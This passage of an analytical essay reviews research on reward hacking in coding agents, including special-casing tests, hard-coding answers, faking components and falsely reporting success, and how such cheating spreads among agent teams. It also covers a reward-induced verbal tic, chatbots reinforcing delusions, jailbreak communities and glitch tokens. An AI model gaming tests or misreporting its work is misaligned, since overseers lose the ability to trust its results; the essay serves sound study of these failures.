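The hidden tests were an imperfect way to detect reward hacking. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, seven were reward hacks, three used rules of thumb, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions passed every hidden test. When GPT-5 judged submissions to the clearly stated problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Zhong and colleagues' model judges did worse on the larger SWE-bench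 tasks, where they caught only 42 to 65 percent of the cheating.

Some hard-coding failed even the visible tests because the agent had covered only a few of them. *ImpossibleBench* would not count such an attempt as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts special-casing whether or not it works, but does not count reading the test file alone.

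### What reasoning training adds

Both benchmarks are about code, where a score is easy to exploit because a program calculates it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests whether the behavior extends beyond code, using eight settings, five of which involve no coding. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking, particularly in a model already in use.

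In one test, the model must summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. The grading program, which the model can read, checks only the format of the answers. A model cheats if it invents a summary for the empty file, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. In another test, the model works in customer service and must give each customer a link for rating the conversation. If it omits the link for 30 percent of rude customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its score is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the second rate keeps accidental omissions from raising the score.

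Every leading model they tested exploited most of the settings at least occasionally. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least.

The researchers also compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made one model by training the other with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model with this extra training cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This comparison is better evidence about the role of training than anything a user could collect, and it is consistent with Anthropic's explanation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

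However, reasoning training also makes models more capable. Some of the models without it couldn't get far enough in the summary task to cheat, so part of the increase reflects ability. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a general way of pursuing a score, because they had no access to the training runs.

Letting a model skip or abandon an impossible task greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models and Grok, but had no effect on the other models or made them cheat slightly more. That matches what Zhong and colleagues had seen with Claude Opus 4.1. Forbidding the exact exploit reduced cheating by every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already cheated at a low rate. A developer can only write such an instruction after learning about the exploit, and users' complaints are one way to learn about it.

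### How cheating spreads among agents

Programmers now often run several agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens when one of them cheats. Vaid gave the agents contest problems from *ImpossibleBench* and told every agent not to special-case, and to write ABORT and explain if it couldn't finish. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

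Working alone, that model cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code, which showed whether the system had accepted it. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The teams also cheated before there was anything to copy: 33 percent of agents did so in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68. These two groups differ in both the sentence and the team setting. But without the sentence, team agents cheated about 6 percent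 of the time, close to the 7 percent for lone agents, so the sentence is probably responsible. The loose prompts in *ImpossibleBench* had a similar effect, making cheating common without instructing models to cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show the agent a method that works. Permission matters, because a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, although the code was the same. Seeing a working method seems to matter too, because 68 percent is still a large majority, and even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one cheated.

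Vaid tested how far a cheat would spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code was labeled as accepted. The share of cheaters grew from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if it had no label.

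The cheating persisted in only some conditions. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception throughout, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so this doesn't show why it behaved differently.

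A programmer watching a single assistant would have had little chance of finding any of this, because the same model behaved well when it worked alone. The researchers also planted the first cheat in most cases, and the experiments don't show how often one arises in the teams of agents that companies use.

### How often does this happen in ordinary work?

The 2025 rates are out of date. Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, at rates that vary widely with the model and the test. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, lists rates of 45 percent for both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks. With an instruction not to cheat, the rates fell to 25 percent for Opus 4.5 and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic report, gives rates for Claude Mythos Preview of 37.5 percent without the instruction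 and 20 percent with it. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, as they would be if Anthropic ran 40 trials of each. In that case the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and the difference between 45 and 37.5 percent could easily be chance.

Even a precise rate on impossible tasks would not tell a programmer how often to expect cheating. If q is the share of tasks with a faulty test, c the cheating rate on those and s the rate on sound tasks, the overall rate is

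qc + (1 − q)s

*ImpossibleBench* measures how often models cheat when tests contradict the problem description. *EvilGenie* gives some evidence of how often such faults occur unplanned and how often models cheat without them. Nine of its 154 problems unintentionally had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. For example, one problem allowed any pair of numbers of a certain form, but its test accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded answers to four of the nine faulty problems and one of the 145 sound ones. Its overall rate was about 3 percent, but four of the five cases came from the 6 percent of problems that were faulty.

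Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that impossible tasks exaggerate something that really happens. The kind of fault also matters a lot. On LiveCodeBench problems with deliberately wrong answers, GPT-5 cheated almost 0 percent of the time in a comparable setup with tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is false.

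Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a wrong test is often the right thing for a programmer to do, and that it counts as cheating in *ImpossibleBench* only because the instructions forbid it. Many real requests include no such rule. Code that handles a special case can also be legitimate, because some inputs need separate treatment.

Recent studies of more ordinary tasks have found little blatant cheating. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent-model combinations on small projects, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. Over 12 attempts, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported success, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked 504 steps by four coding agents and found no case in which an agent's version passed while the project's original tests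 failed. It did find 13 cases in which an agent claimed to have finished work it hadn't.

Agents may also exploit tests in ways that these checks would miss. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to get existing software running. When a component was missing, some wrote a fake replacement so that the tests passed and then reported success. Telling agents not to fake components reduced the behavior but didn't stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted.

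The share of real requests in which the tests and the instructions disagree, q, is still unknown. Researchers could estimate it by searching *SWE-chat* for such conflicts and reading what the agents did next, including in sessions where the developer never complained.

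## Can an odd habit be traced to its cause in training?

Rewards can also teach a model habits unrelated to passing a test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the most detailed public attempt to trace such a habit, explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins when nobody had asked about them.

### From a complaint about tone to a word count

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Tone is hard to measure, so OpenAI looked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

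A rise of 175 percent means that the word became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so readers can't tell how noticeable the change was. Hardly anyone would notice a rise from 4 to 11 responses in 100,000, but nearly everyone would notice a rise from 4 to 11 in 100. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 complained that the word turned up in almost every conversation, and quoted lines such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI had also seen the increase and began a second analysis.

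### Where the goblins were

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which came with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives a relative rate for each group:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
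- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses, whatever the total number of mentions. If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, for example, about 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses and 100 in the other 97,500.

From this, OpenAI knew where to look, but not why the goblins were there. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. The system prompt calls for playful language, which could bring out goblins by itself. OpenAI had also trained the model for this personality. The ratio of 78 combines any effects of all three. OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That isn't a strong argument, because a model that had picked up goblin jokes from the internet would still make most of them when instructed to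 be playful.

OpenAI's comparison of two models is more helpful. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* and Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) report how much goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Cynical | +453% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Little change or a fall |

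Mentions became about 40 times as common in Nerdy and 1.64 times as common in the default personality, so the ratio between the two grew by a factor of about 24. If the ratio of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and the default personality is typical of everything except Nerdy, then the ratio under GPT-5.2 was only about 78 / 24, or roughly 3. A playful prompt and users who like fantasy could easily explain a threefold difference. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt or a very different group of users started using Nerdy, they are unlikely to explain the growth since then, and it is more probable that the model itself had changed.

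### What the reward scores showed

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to search the model's responses from reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out from the others because it gave higher scores to the responses containing those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

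Comparing responses to the same task ruled out the possibility that goblins were simply more common in tasks where scores were high anyway. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favoring the creatures. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would favor the creatures about once in 75 tries, and the same percentage across more datasets would be rarer still. So the reward probably did favor the creatures, though the percentage doesn't show how large the bonus was.

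It is less clear what the reward preferred. Responses with goblins may also have been more whimsical in other ways, and the goblins may have come along with the whimsy. OpenAI could check this by changing "a goblin in the contract" to "a problem in the contract", leaving the rest of the response alone, and scoring both versions. It reported no such test. Either way, training would make goblins more common, but the answer affects the remedy. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, predicts that a model without goblins will find another stylistic marker. OpenAI did find a whole family of them, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

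### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2 to 6 percent, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. OpenAI inferred that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it, which is plausible because the same weights produce every personality.

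However, the two rates would also rise together if something else in the training, such as another reward signal, encouraged goblins everywhere. In the released products, the proportional increases were far from equal, at 3,881 percent for Nerdy and 64 percent for the default. These figures compare two finished models in real conversations, while OpenAI's tracking used samples from training, so the two results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI did not explain the difference.

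It also described a second way the habit spread. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for later training. Once a reward has made the model mention goblins more often, some of the reused responses mention goblins too, and training on those examples strengthens the habit even where the reward never applied. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5.

### A model that never had the personality

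Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but this is weak evidence about the cause. If Nerdy users had moved to other personalities and seen goblin mentions as rarely as other users did, mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent whether the goblins came from the reward or only from the prompt.

GPT-5.5 is more informative because it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. So the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt or the people who chose it. According to the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the model-comparison site LM Arena also saw the creature words in its traffic, though it had added no instruction about creatures. This suggests that the habit was in the model's weights.

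OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the goblin habit. The company has confirmed only that it used goblin-filled examples, but the training may also have included the Nerdy reward, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily pick up the habit without that reward.

Employees noticed the goblin mentions as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Users found the line, which appeared twice, when OpenAI posted the instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the training data.

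### Measured, inferred and untested

| OpenAI's claim | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions rose after GPT-5.1 | Measured | The starting rate |
| Mentions were concentrated in Nerdy | Measured | Separate effects of users, prompt and training |
| The Nerdy reward scored creature responses higher | Measured | The size of the difference |
| The reward made goblins more common in Nerdy | Inferred | A training run without the reward |
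| The habit spread from Nerdy to other conversations | Inferred | The same run, checked without the Nerdy prompt |
| Reused responses strengthened the habit | Untested | A training run with filtered examples |
| Removing the reward and filtering the data will end it | Untested | Results from a model trained that way |

The missing training run would have started from a copy of the model saved before the Nerdy training and repeated everything except the Nerdy reward. If goblin mentions then stayed level both with and without the prompt, the reward caused the rise and the spread. If they still rose half as much, something else caused that half. Two more runs with filtered examples, one with the reward and one without, would show how much reusing responses added.

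OpenAI had practical reasons not to do this. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies commit an entire data center to a training run for months. Removing a reward that nobody wanted was also worthwhile even if it was only part of the cause. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if a successor never mentions goblins, no one could tell from that which change mattered.

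In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment on how far such a habit spreads. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate responses that mentioned goblins under a single system prompt, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama mentioned goblins in 60 percent of responses under that prompt and 51 percent under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit spread much less, and the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

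The model's earlier training changed this result. Training under any of three persona prompts, on its own, led the model to mention goblins in only 0.4 percent of responses under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues then gave the same training to a model that had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, and its rate under other prompts rose from 46 to 68 percent. So a persona's habit may spread much more easily once the ordinary assistant has it too.

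This makes the reused examples look more important than OpenAI's account suggests. They could have introduced goblins into ordinary responses, and more Nerdy training could then have strengthened the habit everywhere. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits differently. In a separate coding experiment where Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, a model that learned to cheat under a programmer's prompt cheated about as often under a prompt that forbade cheating.

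Zhao and colleagues also found a possible remedy. During training, they penalized any change in how the model responded without a system prompt. The penalty cut Llama's goblin mentions under other prompts from 51 to 6 percent and left the habit intact under the prompt they had used to train it.

OpenAI could trace the goblins as far as it did because it could search for a word and had the reward scores for every response. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most side effects of a reward will be harder to find, because they will be small shifts in formatting or in how often a model uses its tools. Flattery also has no single word to search for, and OpenAI published no comparable audit of GPT-4o's rewards. A searchable word isn't enough without the scores. Researchers had already documented words that became suspiciously common in scientific abstracts, but *Verbal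 tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, lists the mechanism as unsettled.

### Did a blog post start it?

Some users suggested instead that the model might have adopted the name "Research Goblin" from a blog post, if the post and the discussion around it had entered the training data. In September 2025, two months before GPT-5.1, Willison (2025) wrote in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* that he had started calling GPT-5 Thinking by that name.

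Older conversations show that Willison's post can't have been the origin, although the timing had seemed to fit. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports finding "gremlin" in the blogger's own chat history on November 23, 2024, and "goblin" on March 27, 2025, more than five months before the post. One person who had found the theory convincing dropped it on learning that other users were discussing the goblins in April 2025. The post may still have added a little to the later growth.

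The early sightings also limit OpenAI's explanation, because they came before GPT-5.1. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit may have started earlier and linked to a Reddit thread about it. Reinforcement learning strengthens things a model already does sometimes, so the first mentions of goblins must have come from somewhere else. Ace Linguist suspects posts from Tumblr and Reddit, where people like to call themselves goblins and gremlins, but admits that this is a guess. The guess is compatible with OpenAI's account, since the model could have picked up the word from internet text and the reward could have made it use the word more often.

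### When the change is in the product

Sometimes the trigger lies outside training. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, made antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, was removing the posts by July 9.

xAI blamed a software update from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts*.

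Instructions are much easier to test as a cause than a reward signal. Without retraining the model, xAI could give it the same posts with and without the old instructions and compare the replies. Grok's outburst also began suddenly, while mentions of goblins increased over several models and outlasted the personality that had encouraged them.

But xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that the company had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. She thought that Grok's training had probably played a role too. Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI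 apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The instructions could explain why the behavior started that week, and Grok's training could explain why the instructions had such an extreme effect. Giving the same instructions to another company's model would help to separate the two causes.

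## Who outside laboratories and universities finds these behaviors, and how?

Several people who helped explain the earlier cases had no institutional backing. Simon Willison compared ChatGPT's old and new system prompts on his own blog, Gwern Branwen proposed a theory about Bing's training in a forum thread, and a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted ChatGPT's prompts. They belong to a loose community of people who experiment with chatbots and post the results.

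For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately got models to do things their developers did not want, which is a narrower activity than noticing something odd. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first contacted the people most active in online discussions, then asked each for more names. The interviewees included software engineers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google, so the community and the laboratories already overlapped.

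### How practitioners work

Most of the 28 did this for fun, usually in their own time. One wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the comic-book character Drax, but got a story in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged. Another would wonder whether a model could do something and then spend an hour or two on trial and error. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the technology openly. Some wanted a job in the field or attention online.

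People outside laboratories and universities posted their findings on Twitter (now X), Reddit, and various Discord and Slack channels, and a few collected other people's examples in blog posts. Longer investigations often appear on LessWrong. One interviewee thought the active group on Twitter was "maybe at most like a dozen people". Someone would post a strange reply from a model, and the others would adapt the idea and post their results. Each attempt usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon.

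This work doesn't require a theory. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons" because it kept him from believing his own hype about things he didn't understand. The approach is close to Steinle's exploratory experimentation, except that Steinle's experimenters vary the conditions systematically. Most interviewees kept no organized record of their prompts or results, although many thought they should. Much of what the community knew was in screenshots scattered around the web.

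If people don't record their failed attempts to reproduce a behavior, others can't tell how rare it is. Suppose a prompt produces an odd reply once in 100 tries on average, and 40 people each try it five times. The chance that at least one of them gets the reply is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If people post only their successes, everyone else will think the prompt works reliably.

The community decides whom to believe mainly by trying the reported prompt, which takes a minute and is nearly free. But developers kept changing the models, so a prompt that failed a week later might still have worked when someone posted it. For a stronger check, some practitioners wrote their own system prompt containing a known answer and an instruction not to reveal it, so they could tell whether the model had really leaked the text. Nobody outside Microsoft could check Bing's supposed rules this way.

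Other people generate many replies to the same prompt and count how many show the behavior. One interviewee complained that when 12 of 100 replies are toxic, some people conclude that "the model is 12% toxic". The figure describes only that prompt, which somebody probably chose because it had already produced a toxic reply.

### When ordinary users run the tests

Most people who find a fault do so by accident. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies how users detect and investigate harmful behavior in systems they use every day. It covers 15 cases from before the chatbot era, involving products such as search engines, translation programs and a credit card. In a complete case, somebody notices a problem and tells others, people propose and test explanations, and the company responds.

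In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognize a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for its previews, and this preview showed only the lighter-skinned man on the call. When the user swapped the two sides of the picture, the preview still showed the same man.

Thousands of people joined in. One made a long picture with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the cause might be McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. These users were doing controlled experiments, though with very few pictures.

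One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. A rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with that many trials, so the experiment could have revealed a strong preference but not a slight one. Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra later agreed that individual tweets could not establish a systematic bias. They tested the program on a larger scale and found systematic differences by race and gender (*Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021).

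Yee and colleagues also identified a mechanism that users could not have seen from outside. The program scored every point in a picture for how likely people were to look at it, and centered the preview on the highest-scoring point. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the first gets the whole preview, so a tiny difference in scores can lead to a large difference in who appears. They recommended that Twitter stop cropping pictures this way. Twitter had tested the program for bias before using it and had missed the problem.

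Public attention is a poor guide to whether users are right. Small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They filed nearly 700 lawsuits but never proved it. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel could not score below 2.5 out of 10, even if a guest chose the worst option for everything, but hardly anybody noticed their discovery. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp case drew more attention because the business owners had more at stake and, unlike the hotel guests, had a forum where they could talk to each other.

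One example can establish some complaints, while others require a comparison. When Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas, a single case was enough to show the problem. But when the researcher Latanya Sweeney saw an advertisement about arrest records next to her own name, she had to search for many names to find out whether such ads appeared more often with Black-sounding ones. Similarly, one chatbot reply encouraging self-harm is enough to establish a complaint, but showing that a chatbot has become more flattering requires comparing its replies with earlier ones.

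### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins, two researchers in SERI-MATS, a training program for AI safety research, found that GPT-3 could not repeat certain words. When asked to repeat one, it might reply with something unrelated or an insult. They named their LessWrong post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, after the most famous of the words. They also found that many of these words made GPT-3's answers vary at a setting where the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

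Rumbelow and Watkins found the words by studying a model's internal numbers, not by chatting with it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Rumbelow and Watkins were grouping the 50,257 tokens used by GPT-2 and GPT-3 by their embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* explains that the same strange tokens kept turning up closest to the centers of the groups, so they asked the models about them. Ordinary users of GPT-3 could not have found the tokens this way because they did not have the model's embeddings.

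Readers supplied part of the explanation in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. One found several of the names in a ranking of the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever-larger numbers. One member, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times. In June 2023, Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 still misread part of this username as "jndl" or "JDL".

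The usernames became tokens because of how developers build a vocabulary. A program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so a name that appears tens of thousands of times can end up as one token. If the text used to train the model contains few of the pages where that name appears, the model learns almost nothing about the token.

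Rumbelow and Watkins had found a striking effect and had a good guess about its origin, but they had no reliable way to tell which tokens were affected. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* calls their list of 140 tokens "somewhat imperfect" and notes that some were glitchier than others. Land and Bartolo (2024) developed an automatic method for finding such tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They worked at Cohere, an AI company, so this work was done inside a laboratory.

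Their method relies on traces that training leaves in the embeddings. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, except for weight decay, which shrinks the embedding slightly at every step. If each step removes one part in 10,000, an embedding that nothing else changes shrinks to less than 1 percent of its original length after 50,000 steps. A very short embedding is therefore a sign that the token rarely appeared in the training text.

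Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing. Training then pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction, because they are never the right next word. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens they know to be unused, which gives a reference u, and calculate the distance of every other embedding e from it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near 0 means the two vectors point the same way, so the token is suspect. The researchers then take the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and ask the model to repeat them. They count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent even when the prompt makes it the obvious answer.

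The researchers could check the method directly on OLMo because its training data is public. The tokens with suspicious embeddings were indeed rare in that data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as undertrained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175 of those, or 92 percent, with about a fiftieth of the tests. Across the models the researchers examined, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary was severely undertrained.

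SolidGoldMagikarp was not among the problem tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the GPT-2 models they tested. They did confirm it in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text, as one would expect if the problem comes from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training data. Google's Gemma team also fixed a fault that Land and Bartolo reported.

Amateurs also kept investigating glitch tokens. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* describes how several days of work traced almost every token on the 2023 list to a source. In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) linked to a similar search through the 128,000 tokens of a new Chinese model, done mostly by asking the model to repeat each one.

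### Spiral personas

The second finding is much harder to establish. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), Adele Lopez described looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and finding people who posted long messages on behalf of chatbot characters. These characters, which she called spiral personas, claimed to be conscious and wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and awakening.

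Typically, a user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user introduced the character on Reddit, often under a joint name, and by June had begun a project with it, such as a manifesto, a new forum or a campaign for AI rights. Many users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce similar characters in other people's chats. Lopez thought most of the characters were harmful because they reinforced false beliefs, but she stressed that psychosis was the exception and that some cases seemed harmless.

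Lopez had a large collection of dated public posts, in which she found almost no cases before January and a sharp rise at the start of April. The rise began before the flattering GPT-4o update of late April, which many people blamed, so she suspected OpenAI's March 27 update instead. This fits other evidence that GPT-4o was already flattering people before the late April update.

But the posts can't show that a change in the model caused the rise. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from somebody else, so seeds could have spread rapidly that month even if the model hadn't changed. Lopez also found that GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases, but it was the default model in by far the most popular chatbot, so it would probably have started most of them even if other models were equally susceptible. She listed heavy cannabis use, mental illness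 and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group of similar Reddit users who had no such character, nobody can tell how much these factors raise the risk.

Lopez gave a few of the seeds to GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a character of the right kind. This shows that a short text can be enough, but a few tries are too few to give a useful rate. She also asked several models to translate a message that a persona had written in emojis and alchemical symbols, and concluded from their overlapping answers that the message had some meaning. She could have checked this by shuffling the symbols and asking for translations again. If those translations overlapped just as much, the models would only be producing the usual content of such messages.

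Lopez's word "parasitic" drew objections. A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* pointed out that it left out the users' point of view. They might believe they were helping conscious beings in trouble, which would make their behavior misguided altruism. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, noted that the comparison with parasites had so far been mostly descriptive and asked what it would predict. Lopez's collection could not help settle what the users believed, because a chatbot had often written the posts in it, but interviews with users could.

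In a case study by Lu and colleagues, Qwen encouraged a simulated user who believed the model was conscious. This supports the idea that a chatbot can drift into this role without a seed, but it doesn't explain why so many of Lopez's characters were interested in spirals.

### Spiral-Bench

Sam Paech, an independent researcher, built Spiral-Bench, a test of how strongly chatbots reinforce users' delusions. The Decoder covered it in August 2025 in *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. In each of 30 conversations, the open-weight model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may pursue a conspiracy theory or develop a grand idea of their own. The tested model replies for 20 turns, and GPT-5 then grades the replies for behavior such as pushing back, praising the user and treating a delusion as true.

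An automated user and an automated judge let one person compare many models. In the first results, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder. Unlike Lopez, Paech could test every model with the same kind of user and keep a record of the failures.

However, Paech's Spiral-Bench used only one kind of simulated user, a seeker. Tim Hua, in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), ran a separate test with simulated people who were at risk of psychosis or in real danger. Claude Sonnet 4 had done badly on Spiral-Bench but did quite well on Hua's test. Hua concluded that the model was susceptible to Paech's seeker but not to the other characters.

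Paech had also tested models through the API, while people with delusions mostly talk to the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, adapted his test to include the app. They ran 14 of his opening prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. For the app, student assistants copied every message by hand. Two of them graded each reply, rating the strength of each behavior from 1 to 3.

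GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o, which agrees with Paech's original results and with what users had been saying. The students' grades for individual behaviors agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41), but the main results were the same whichever student's grades the researchers used, and when GPT-5 did the grading.

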